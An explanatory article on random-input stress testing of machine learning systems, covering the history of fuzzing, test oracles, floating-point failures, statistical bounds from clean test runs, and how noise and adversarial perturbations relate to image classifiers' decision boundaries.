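# Random-input stress testing of machine learning systems

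## What random-input testing is and which faults it looks for

Random-input testing checks software by running it on inputs that are randomly generated or altered rather than chosen by a person. In its automated form, called fuzzing, a tool runs a program on very many such inputs and monitors it for failures. The method comes from ordinary software engineering, where it has been used for almost forty years. In machine learning, its targets include the libraries that multiply matrices, the servers that pass requests to a model, and the trained model itself. These parts fail in different ways, so a test that exposes a fault in one may be unable to detect a fault in another.

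### Origins

On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was logged in to his office Unix machine over a telephone line. Rain had made the line noisy, and the noise added stray characters to what he typed. He expected this to garble his commands, but was surprised that it also crashed common programs. In *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, a 2008 text from UW-Madison, Miller recalls that he turned the puzzle into a project for his operating systems course and chose the name "fuzz" to evoke random, unstructured data. Three groups of students took on the project, and one of them, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, got results.

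In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989; journal version 1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So tested 88 programs (editors, compilers, command shells, document formatters) on seven versions of Unix. On each of the six versions they tested at any length, between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung. IBM's AIX had the lowest failure rate, but 12 of the 49 programs tested on it still failed, even though it was a released product that had been through commercial testing.

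The early `fuzz` tools for Unix already covered the full fuzzing loop of generating input, running the program, checking for failure and recording the result. A program named `fuzz` wrote a stream of random characters, and a script fed the stream to the program under test. When that program ended, the script looked for a core file, the memory dump that Unix leaves after a crash, and saved it with the input that caused it. A tester could then replay the failure and trace it to a line of code. Many of the failures came from programs that ran past the end of an array. Another came from the error handling in `units`, a program that converts between units of measurement. It trapped floating-point errors, but its error handler only added one to a counter and returned to the faulty calculation, so the program looped forever.

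Testing specialists disliked random testing because it lacked a formal model, while developers doubted its practical value. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), a paper on random tests of C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, records their typical reply: "Nobody would do that." McKeeman grants that the objection has substance. A team with a long list of known bugs gains little from finding more, so he recommends random testing mainly for software that is already in fairly good order. Miller and colleagues partly answered the objection by showing that some of their crashes came from input a user might carelessly type, and others from `gets`, an unsafe input routine that was one of the ways the Internet worm broke into machines. How much a random failure matters therefore depends on whether an accident or an attacker could produce similar input, which cannot be determined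 from the failure alone.

*Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote, describes coverage-guided fuzzing, a later version that is now in common use. The tester supplies some starting inputs, called seeds. The tool picks a seed, makes a random change to it (a mutation), runs the program on the result and records which blocks of code ran. If the input reached a block that no earlier input had reached, the tool adds that input to the seeds and later mutates it further. Over many rounds, the mutated inputs reach parts of the program that purely random inputs would almost never reach.

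The original method still finds bugs. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) ran updated versions of the old tools and made 9 of 74 utilities fail on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS. Pointer and array errors were still common. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) compared old and new fuzzers on ten Linux utilities, testing both the usual human-written version of each and a version that AI agents had written from the manual. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 of them in the human-written programs. The coverage-guided fuzzer AFL++ found 10 of the 17 crashes and the old tool found the other 7, with no overlap. Three of those seven were in `less`, a program for paging through text. AFL++ could not test `less` at all because it needs a terminal, so the difference in what the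 tools found is partly due to which programs they could run. One crash in the shell `dash` happened because the code treated characters as signed numbers, and some of them became negative positions in a table. The equation formatter `eqn` had failed in the same way in the first study.

### The choices behind a test

Setting up a random test requires choosing a target, an input distribution, an oracle and a stopping point. The target may be a single function, a complete program or a network service, and it usually has more inputs than the obvious one. McKeeman randomly generated compiler settings as well as source code, and the first such test showed that one compiler could not compile its own header files. Targets can also do damage. A shell may execute some of the random text it receives, including commands that cause a reboot, so Shafique and colleagues ran their shells inside isolated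 containers.

The input distribution is the rule by which chance produces inputs. Four kinds recur in tests of machine learning systems.

Pure noise is the random input that takes the least effort to generate. Examples are the first `fuzz` streams and an image in which a random number generator sets every pixel independently. A program that checks its input usually rejects noise early. McKeeman found that random characters seldom got past a C compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols, although one compiler crashed on a line too long for its buffer.

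A mutated seed is a real input with a small random change. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), a coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks, adds a little random noise to the pixels of a handwritten digit image and clips the result to the range of the training images. For text, it deletes, inserts or substitutes one character at a random place.

Randomly built valid inputs obey the target's rules but are otherwise random. McKeeman generated C programs from a grammar with a probability for each rule. He distinguished seven levels of quality, from strings of characters up to programs that conform fully to the language standard and resemble real code, and each level tested deeper parts of the compiler. Correct words and symbols in random order revealed a compiler that crashed on the constant 1E1000, a number too large for its floating-point format. Grammatically correct programs revealed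 one that rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`. Some programs compiled and ran only after their variables were declared and their types matched, and he could then compare their results. However, a large share of the fifth-level programs were wasted because they stopped on a division by zero. Many C operators return 0 or 1, so a random divisor is often 0. The same idea works for graphical programs. Miller and Cooksey recall a 2000 study in which random but valid mouse clicks and keystrokes crashed or hung at least 45% of the Windows applications.

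Testing with natural data from outside the training distribution is specific to machine learning. For example, a photograph of a shoe can be shrunk to the model's input size and given to a model trained only on handwritten digits. The data is not corrupted, and the only random step is drawing examples from a collection.

Random characters rarely form a valid program, so a compiler rejects most of them at its first stage. An image classifier has no such stage, because any grid of pixels of the right size and range is formally valid input, even static. A failure rate, the probability that an input causes a failure, is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs, since the same compiler would have very different failure rates on random characters and on random valid programs.

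Stopping points tend to be arbitrary. Shafique and colleagues limited the old fuzzer to 4,280 test cases, about 12 gigabytes. Several of their AFL++ runs were still finding new paths through the code after days. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, the cycle continues until the programmer runs out of time or has enough bugs to work on. Miller and colleagues admitted at the outset that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in any program they had tested.

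### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a result counts as a failure. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from. The source may be a formal specification, other material such as an earlier version of the program, or expectations that apply to nearly all software, such as that it should not crash. If none of these is enough, a person has to check the output.

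In traditional fuzzing, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise. Testers can apply this rule without knowing what the program is for because, as McKeeman puts it, "A crash is never the right answer." But the rule misses wrong output from programs that keep running. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a Java compiler that outputs the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which passes as long as it does not crash.

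Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every run it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct run. The crash-or-hang rule is not sound, because it accepts wrong answers. It is nearly complete, but any time limit makes it reject some correct runs that are merely slow. For example, Shafique and colleagues counted a hang in `dc`, a calculator, when random letters happened to form an enormous power. The calculation was legitimate and would have finished given enough time and memory.

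Differential testing catches some wrong answers that a tester looking only for crashes would miss. The tester runs the same input through two or more implementations that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so it is practical to run millions of tests. However, correct programs can also disagree. Two C compilers may differ because the language standard allows it, and two numerical programs may differ in the last digits because they round at different points. McKeeman dealt with rounding by printing only a few significant digits of each result. Testers of machine learning libraries have the same problem when they compare a function's output on a processor with its output on a graphics card. Too strict a tolerance produces many false alarms, and too loose a one hides real errors. Differential testing also misses any mistake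 that the implementations share.

*Oracles for Random Testing*, a post on the computer scientist John Regehr's blog, lists further oracles. A tester can apply a function and then its inverse and check that the original input comes back, or change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and check that it doesn't. A tester can also set a limit on memory or time, or write consistency checks into the code and see whether any fail. The usual oracle for numerical faults is a consistency check that no result is infinite or undefined.

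### Three layers and their typical faults

A machine learning system can be divided into software, arithmetic and a trained model. The software layer contains the libraries and the server that queues requests and returns answers. Its faults resemble those of the Unix utilities. For example, a library function that takes tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a stated shape, may read memory outside the array and crash if it doesn't check for odd shapes, such as one with a dimension of length zero. For this layer, the oracle that counts a crash or hang as a failure works much as it did in 1990.

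Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, as a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, all in binary. The number of digits limits precision, and the exponent limits range. Machine learning systems use short formats to gain speed, which tightens both limits. In the 16-bit format called half precision, the largest finite number is 65,504 and the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006. Odd numbers above 2,048 cannot be represented, so 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048.

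The textbook *Numerical Computing with IEEE Arithmetic* describes overflow as what happens when the exact result is finite but larger in absolute value than the largest floating-point number. Nearly all modern hardware follows an arithmetic standard under which the computer then normally stores Inf (infinity). Underflow happens when a result is too close to zero for the format, so it loses digits or becomes zero. Operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0 or Inf/Inf, produce NaN ("not a number").

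Suppose that a classifier with two classes gives them the scores 12 and 3. To turn scores into probabilities it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

p₁ = e¹² / (e¹² + e³)

The true value is about 0.9999. But e¹² is roughly 162,755, which is too large for half precision, so the computer stores Inf, the sum is also Inf, and Inf/Inf gives NaN. Subtracting the larger score from both before taking the powers fixes this. The result is mathematically the same, and the numbers become e⁰ = 1 and e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0001, which fit. A programmer who forgets the subtraction may not find out for a long time, because the code works as long as both scores stay below 10 and only an unusual input makes it fail. Odena and Goodfellow give this rarity as one reason why numerical errors are so hard to debug, and it is the main argument for looking for them with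 large numbers of random inputs.

The program does not crash when a calculation produces NaN. The NaN spreads through every later addition and multiplication that uses it. It also passes a safety check of the form "stop if the value exceeds the limit", because testing whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false. A check for NaN and Inf catches these cases, but it misses silent faults that produce a finite, plausible but wrong number. To find those, the tester needs to compare the result with another, such as the same calculation in a higher-precision number format.

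A trained model can behave badly even when its code has no bugs and its arithmetic is exact. The typical fault is a confident answer to a meaningless input. For example, a digit classifier has ten outputs, one for each digit, and softmax forces them to add up to one. It has no output for "this is not a digit", so even when given static it must divide all the probability among the ten digits, and the division need not be even. If it reports a 7 with 99% confidence, no crash rule or NaN check will detect the fault. The tester has to decide what the model should have done, perhaps report low confidence or decline to answer. Because this is a judgement about the purpose of the system, the oracle is the hardest of the four choices at this layer.

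### Why ordinary fuzzers fit neural networks badly

Coverage-guided fuzzing depends on a program taking different paths through its code for different inputs, as a text parser does at almost every character. Odena and Goodfellow explain that a neural network, in its basic form, is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The code that implements it has plenty of branches, but many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the network's design fixes. The same lines can therefore run, and the same branches be taken, for a picture of a cat and a screen of static, with only the numbers differing.

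For a fuzzer such as AFL, this removes most of the guidance. The first image covers nearly all the code that any image will cover, so hardly any later mutation counts as new, and the tool is left making random changes to its original seeds. Researchers have proposed other measures of novelty. One is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input has activated. Another is the distance between a network's internal values on a new input and those on earlier inputs. The problem is confined to trained models with fixed tensor shapes. Code coverage keeps much of its usefulness for library functions that must accept tensors of many shapes and number formats, because these functions branch on their arguments.

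Even with a better measure of novelty, a fuzzer favors inputs for being new, regardless of whether they bring a failure closer. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, and it may use gradients, learned predictors of failure or human skill. The gradient of a classifier's output shows, for every pixel, which direction of change increases the score of a wrong answer. Where a random mutation changes the pixels of a 7 up and down by chance, an adversarial tester changes each one in the direction that makes the model more likely to classify the image as a 1. Such a search can find failures that random sampling would almost never find. But because it selects inputs for their effect, the number of failures it finds can't be used to estimate the failure rate on any distribution of ordinary inputs. Independent random draws from a stated distribution do allow such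 an estimate.

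## How many random tests are needed, and what a clean result proves

### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from one fixed distribution, and every test passes. If the failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To get an upper limit on p, the tester finds the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

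(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives the exact form, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence.

A million clean tests support a failure rate below about three in a million. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that rate would still allow up to about 300 failures a day. Supporting a rate below one in a hundred million takes about 300 million tests without a failure. Running them takes five minutes for a small function that runs a million times a second, but almost a year for a model that answers ten requests a second.

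The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n tests would happen less than one time in twenty. It is easy to mistake this for the probability that the program is good enough. No finite number of tests brings the upper limit on the failure rate down to zero. A single failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and if developers then fix the fault, they have to start counting tests again because the program has changed.

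### The bound covers only the distribution sampled

The p in this calculation is the failure rate on the distribution that produced the tests. Suppose an image classifier crashes on completely black pictures, and one user in 10,000 uploads one because the lens cap was on. A tester feeds the classifier uniform noise, with each of the 784 pixels of a small image set independently to one of 256 levels. The chance of an all-black image is then 1 in 256⁷⁸⁴, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Even a trillion tests would almost certainly miss the crash, and the users' failure rate would still be one in 10,000. Random tests can also overestimate the users' failure rate, since a model that fails on most noise may never receive any from its users.

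Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence in a program's daily performance. Peculiar inputs are good for finding failures. Gaining confidence requires inputs that follow the operational distribution, which is the mix the program receives in actual use. They expect few failures from tests that use this mix.

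The operational distribution is often hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues point out that a new product has no usage records, that usage changes over time, and that different customers use the same software differently. They also cite an argument that software should handle rare inputs too, because unusual events do occur. Security is harder still, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and those choices can't be predicted from records of ordinary use. If the distribution is available but failures are very rare, importance sampling can reduce the number of tests by drawing more of them from suspect regions and then correcting for the oversampling.

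### Random against partition testing

In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups and runs at least one test from each, rather than leaving the choice of inputs to chance. The groups may be based on the features in a specification or the paths through the code. Chen and colleagues trace the debate over random and partition testing to two books from the late 1970s. One recommended random testing as the final check on a program, and the other called it "probably the poorest" way to choose tests.

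Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing by simulation in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). The simulated programs had inputs divided into 25 or 50 groups. Each group had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of its inputs. Partition testing, with one test per group, was only slightly more likely to find a failure than the same number of random tests. Because random tests save the work of designing groups, Duran and Ntafos concluded that they may often be more cost-effective.

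Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of groups, the number of tests and the failure rates, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In the original case with 25 groups, 32 random tests would have made up the difference. But they noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too many for released software. When they built models in which some small groups failed much more often than the rest, partition testing could be clearly more effective. They attributed its advantage to the extra tests where failures were likely, and found that it mattered much less whether all the inputs in a group behaved alike.

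The chance of finding a failure can depend heavily on which inputs cause it. Suppose that 90% of a function's inputs are ordinary tensors and 10% have a dimension of length zero, and that 5% of all inputs cause a failure. The table gives the chance that ten tests will find at least one failure.

| Where the failures are | Ten random tests | Five from each group | Nine ordinary, one zero-length |
|---|---|---|---|
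| All among zero-length inputs | 40% | 97% | 50% |
| All among ordinary inputs | 40% | 25% | 40% |

Splitting the tests equally among the groups is much better than random testing if the tester has correctly guessed where the failures are, and worse if not. Splitting them in proportion to group size is never worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues report a proof that this is the only allocation with that guarantee when nothing is known about where the failures are. The gain can be small. In one experiment on programs with planted errors, a refined version with one test in each of n equal groups beat random testing by about 7.5% on average.

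*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, argued that partition testing is useful and that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Ntafos objected that allocating tests in exact proportions can require an enormous number of them, and Chen and colleagues replied that approximate proportions are enough. Proportional allocation is also weak at finding rare faults, because a group that holds a millionth of the inputs receives about one test in a million. A tester with a reason to suspect zero-length tensors should test them far more often, but the extra tests can't count towards a 3/n bound on the failure rate in ordinary use.

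### Faults behind an exact condition

In the extreme case, only one value triggers the failure. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-bit field in its input holds one particular number. If all values are equally likely, each random test has a 2⁻³² chance of triggering the failure, or about one in 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, the average wait is 72 minutes, and reaching a 95% chance of finding the fault takes about 3.6 hours. For a 64-bit field, the average wait at the same rate is roughly 585,000 years.

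Coverage-guided fuzzing can avoid most of this wait if the program checks the field one byte at a time and runs new code after each correct byte. The fuzzer finds the first byte after 256 tries on average, keeps that input because it reached new code, and then works on the second byte. Four bytes take about 1,024 tries and eight take about 2,048, so either search takes milliseconds. These figures assume that the fuzzer changes only the right byte each time. If it picks a byte at random from a 1,000-byte file, the four-byte search takes about a million tries, which is still only a second.

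The shortcut disappears when the program compares all 32 bits in one step, because a guess with three correct bytes then runs the same code as a guess with none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares such "magic numbers", such as the identifier at the start of many file formats, to Madagascar. Many species in the island's rainforest live nowhere else, so a world survey that leaves it out misses them all. A fuzzer that never produces the right identifier may run for weeks without a failure while testing only the code that rejects bad files.

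The generator determines how often random inputs meet an exact condition. McKeeman's random C programs often divided by zero, but a generator that picks 32-bit floating-point numbers by setting every bit at random produces a zero only about once in two billion draws. For a function that divides by its input, including zero in a short list of values that the generator uses often helps more than any realistic increase in testing speed.

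### Estimating the chance of something new

The 3/n bound uses only the pass or fail result of each test. A tester who also records what each input made the program do can estimate how much behaviour the tests have not yet reached. Böhme takes this method from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many species, but the number of rare species in the catch gives a good idea of how much is missing. In software testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species can be the path it takes through the code.

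The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed during his wartime work on the Enigma codes, needs only the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons. If n inputs have produced f₁ singletons, then

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁/n

If one of the n inputs is removed from the sample, the others still include its path unless that path was a singleton, which is the case for f₁ of the inputs. The next input is also compared with a sample that doesn't contain it, so the chance that it takes a new path is about f₁/n.

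Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found about 5,000 paths and no crash. Of these paths, 447 were singletons, meaning that only one input had taken them. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or seven in a million, which is one new path about every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 singletons, and the estimate had fallen to eight in ten million.

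A crash that no earlier input had caused would count as new behaviour, so the chance of one is at most the chance of finding any new behaviour. This is a loose limit on crashes. If AFL had drawn its inputs independently from a fixed distribution, the 3/n rule would have given a limit of about five in a hundred million after 12 hours, some 150 times lower. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it measures how quickly the campaign is still reaching new behaviour.

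Estimating the total number of paths is harder. Böhme adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 24 hours, this gave an estimated total of about 5,200 paths, of which AFL had already found 98%. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the estimated total.

One reason for such errors is that both formulas assume a fixed chance for each path. A coverage-guided fuzzer deliberately changes these chances, since each new seed it adds makes nearby paths more likely. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the count seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 paths just before the sixth hour, and then rose steeply. Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries became rarer. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators systematically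 and substantially underestimate the risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The 3/n rule has the same problem, since it also assumes that all tests come from one distribution.

Another bias makes the estimate too high. If the tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths, one unusual input can produce hundreds of singletons. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a first input that runs 23 blocks, which produces an impossible estimated probability of 23. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which cut the typical error to a fifth on eight real programs when the input distribution was fixed. In coverage-guided fuzzing, where the probabilities change during testing, their estimate was still too high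 by a factor of about 30 on average. An older estimator meant to allow for that change was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a species. If each code path is a species, singletons soon disappear in tests of a neural network, and the estimate drops towards zero even if many kinds of wrong answer remain. Böhme notes that the guarantee covers only errors the monitoring tool can recognise, so it excludes silent faults if the tool looks only for crashes.

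### The rising cost of each further discovery

The obvious response to a clean campaign is to run more tests. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much the extra tests find, running two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. To simulate larger fleets of machines, they divided the running time by the number of machines, so six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so the results are optimistic.

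Using 512 machines cut the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in a set of test programs from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only roughly the same number of new faults, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new faults found. On three of the six programs tested with AFL, the number of new seeds grew even more slowly.

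Böhme and Falk attribute the pattern to some faults being much rarer than others. If a program has faults that occur once in 1,000 inputs, once in 2,000, once in 4,000 and so on, each doubling of the number of tests makes one more fault likely to be found. Finding ten more therefore takes 1,024 times as many tests. For a single rare fault, doubling the tests doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance becomes large. The exponential growth in tests depends on a wide spread of rarities, and does not apply if only one fault is left or if all faults are equally likely.

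In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, rents a hundred times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

The law describes a given fuzzer, and a different one may find the same faults more often. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the result, the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. For example, checking a 32-bit field byte by byte reduces the search from 4.3 billion tries to about a thousand.

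## Where random inputs land: the geometry of noise and of unfamiliar data

A run of random tests that finds no failures supports a claim only about the distribution the tester sampled. For images, the easiest distribution to sample is uniform noise. In practice, the images it produces are almost identical in brightness, contrast and texture, even though it gives every possible image the same chance.

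### A million noise images are close to one test

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 values. Suppose each value is uniform between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). One value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Averaging d independent values divides the standard deviation by √d, so for the average brightness of the whole image it is

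0.29 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00074

That is a fifth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Among a million noise images, the brightest and darkest would each differ from mid-grey by only about one step. An average brightness above 0.6 is not unusual for a photograph, but the chance that a noise image has one is less than 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰.

The distances between noise images, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between their values, vary just as little. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the average squared distance between two noise images as d/6. For images with d = 150,528 values, the distance is about 158, and nearly every pair is within 1 of that. Two noise images therefore differ in almost every pixel, but any quantity that averages over many pixels is practically the same for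 both.

Depending on the model, a million such images may test little more than one would. The early layers of an image network respond to small patches, where noise still varies. Later layers combine many patches, and much of the variation cancels out. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million noise images to a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy, and it labelled most of them as 8. They also tried seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Between 539 and 999 of the categories, depending on the network, never came up in a million images, and two networks each put every image in a single category. This noise was faintly structured and only 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than the networks' training images, so the counts may differ for full-size uniform noise.

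*What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled nearly all noise images as birds. Networks with other random starting weights or other architectures did the same, so the bias toward "bird" probably comes from the training data.

Noise remains useful for finding faults that depend on individual values, because each value still varies over its whole range. For more variety, a tester can pick a random brightness, contrast and degree of blur for each image before generating the noise.

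### Why random noise seldom changes a label

A tester can also add noise to a real image. Whether this changes the model's prediction depends on the direction of the noise and on how far the image is from the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to another.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a weighted sum of the input values, adds a constant and chooses the class by the sign of the result, so its boundary is flat. If the image is at distance r from the boundary, the smallest adversarial change has length r and points straight at it. A random direction is different. Its d components share the total length about equally, so each has a typical size of 1/√d. Only one component, the one pointing at the boundary, brings the image closer. Noise of length t therefore covers a distance of only about t/√d towards the boundary,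 and to reach it the noise needs a length of about

t ≈ √d × r

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved this for two-class linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to many classes and to neural networks.

For d = 150,528, the factor √d is about 388. If the smallest adversarial change has length 0.5 and is spread evenly over the image, it alters each value by 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step, which nobody would see. Random noise would need a length of about 194, which alters each value by about 0.5, half the range from black to white, and would obscure the picture.

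Weaker noise crosses the boundary only by chance, and the probability falls quickly as the noise gets weaker. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every value, the distance it moves the input towards the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the boundary is five standard deviations away, and about one noisy copy in 3.5 million crosses it. With σ = 0.05, it is ten standard deviations away, and the probability falls to about 8 in 10²⁴, which is too small for any feasible number of random tests to find the failure.

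A network's boundary can bend, and if it bends towards the image, a random direction may meet it much sooner. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending with balls that touch the boundary from one side without crossing it. At each point of the boundary they take the largest ball that fits. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest of these radii. Their result for networks requires

κ × r ≤ c × m/d

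where c is at most 0.2, and m is 1 for purely random noise. For a 224 × 224 image, the radius must then be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. This is a very strict condition, and they considered κ too hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead they plotted two-dimensional slices of three classifiers' boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met.

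A test can also use noise that is between random and adversarial. The tester picks m random directions, then searches for the smallest combination of them that changes the label. Its length is about √(d/m) × r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the smallest adversarial change. If m is 1% of d, the length is only about 10 times r. In tests on four networks with 1,000 images each, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of this formula for values of m from d/100 to d. In one demonstration, the directions were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random places and sizes. A combination of them too faint to see made a network classify the picture as a pineapple.

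Searching for the best combination of relatively few random directions is more effective than testing many more directions one at a time. On a linear classifier with 150,528 input dimensions, the best of a million random directions needs noise about 80 times as long as the smallest adversarial change to change the prediction. The best combination of 1,000 random directions needs noise about 12 times as long.

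More recent measurements support the picture of a boundary that is close and fairly flat. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the nearest boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one at right angles to that direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. Adversarial examples therefore lie in many directions around an image, rather than at isolated points that a random test narrowly misses. But 50 directions out of 3,072 account for only 1.6% of the squared length of a random change, so random noise still lies mostly outside them. The boundary was also much flatter in random directions than in adversarial ones, as the √d result requires. Adversarial training,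 which trains a network on adversarial examples, moved the boundary further away and flattened it.

### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry allows a tester to estimate how close an adversarial example is without looking for one. Suppose that a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image receive the wrong label. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the distance to the nearest error, for a flat boundary, as

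r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. An error rate of 1% under this noise therefore implies that the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

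They tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

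Part of the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error holds for any model, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a fraction μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, not from the clean photograph. The measured distances for five networks were already close to this limit. A developer who wants errors to be further than that from noisy images has to lower the error rate in noise.

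Combining the formula with the 3/n rule shows how little a longer clean run adds. If the boundary is flat, a thousand noisy copies without an error support a distance to the boundary of at least about 2.7σ, a million support 4.5σ, and a billion support 5.8σ. If it is not flat, a thin region of errors could reach much closer to the image without noticeably raising the error rate.

Ford and colleagues found one exception to this pattern, a digit classifier whose adversarial training had made it more resistant to small changes but no more accurate in noise. Noise was still usually a good check, and it needed little computation. Several published defences against adversarial examples had only hidden the gradients that attackers use, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Results for noise do not apply to every other random change. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate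 in noise, but on images with severely altered contrast its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for ordinary training.

### Confidence far from the training data

An input far from all training data may have no correct label, so testers usually check whether the model reports low confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks with ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they proved that for a large class of these networks, multiplying all the values of almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class as close to 100% as desired.

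The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit has two states. For a fixed pattern of states, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication and one addition, f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies in a convex region with flat sides. As α grows, the point αx moves outward along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so after finitely many crossings the point stays in one region for good. There the score of class k is

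α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is the row of V for that class. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.2α, for example, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical, which is almost always true of a trained network.

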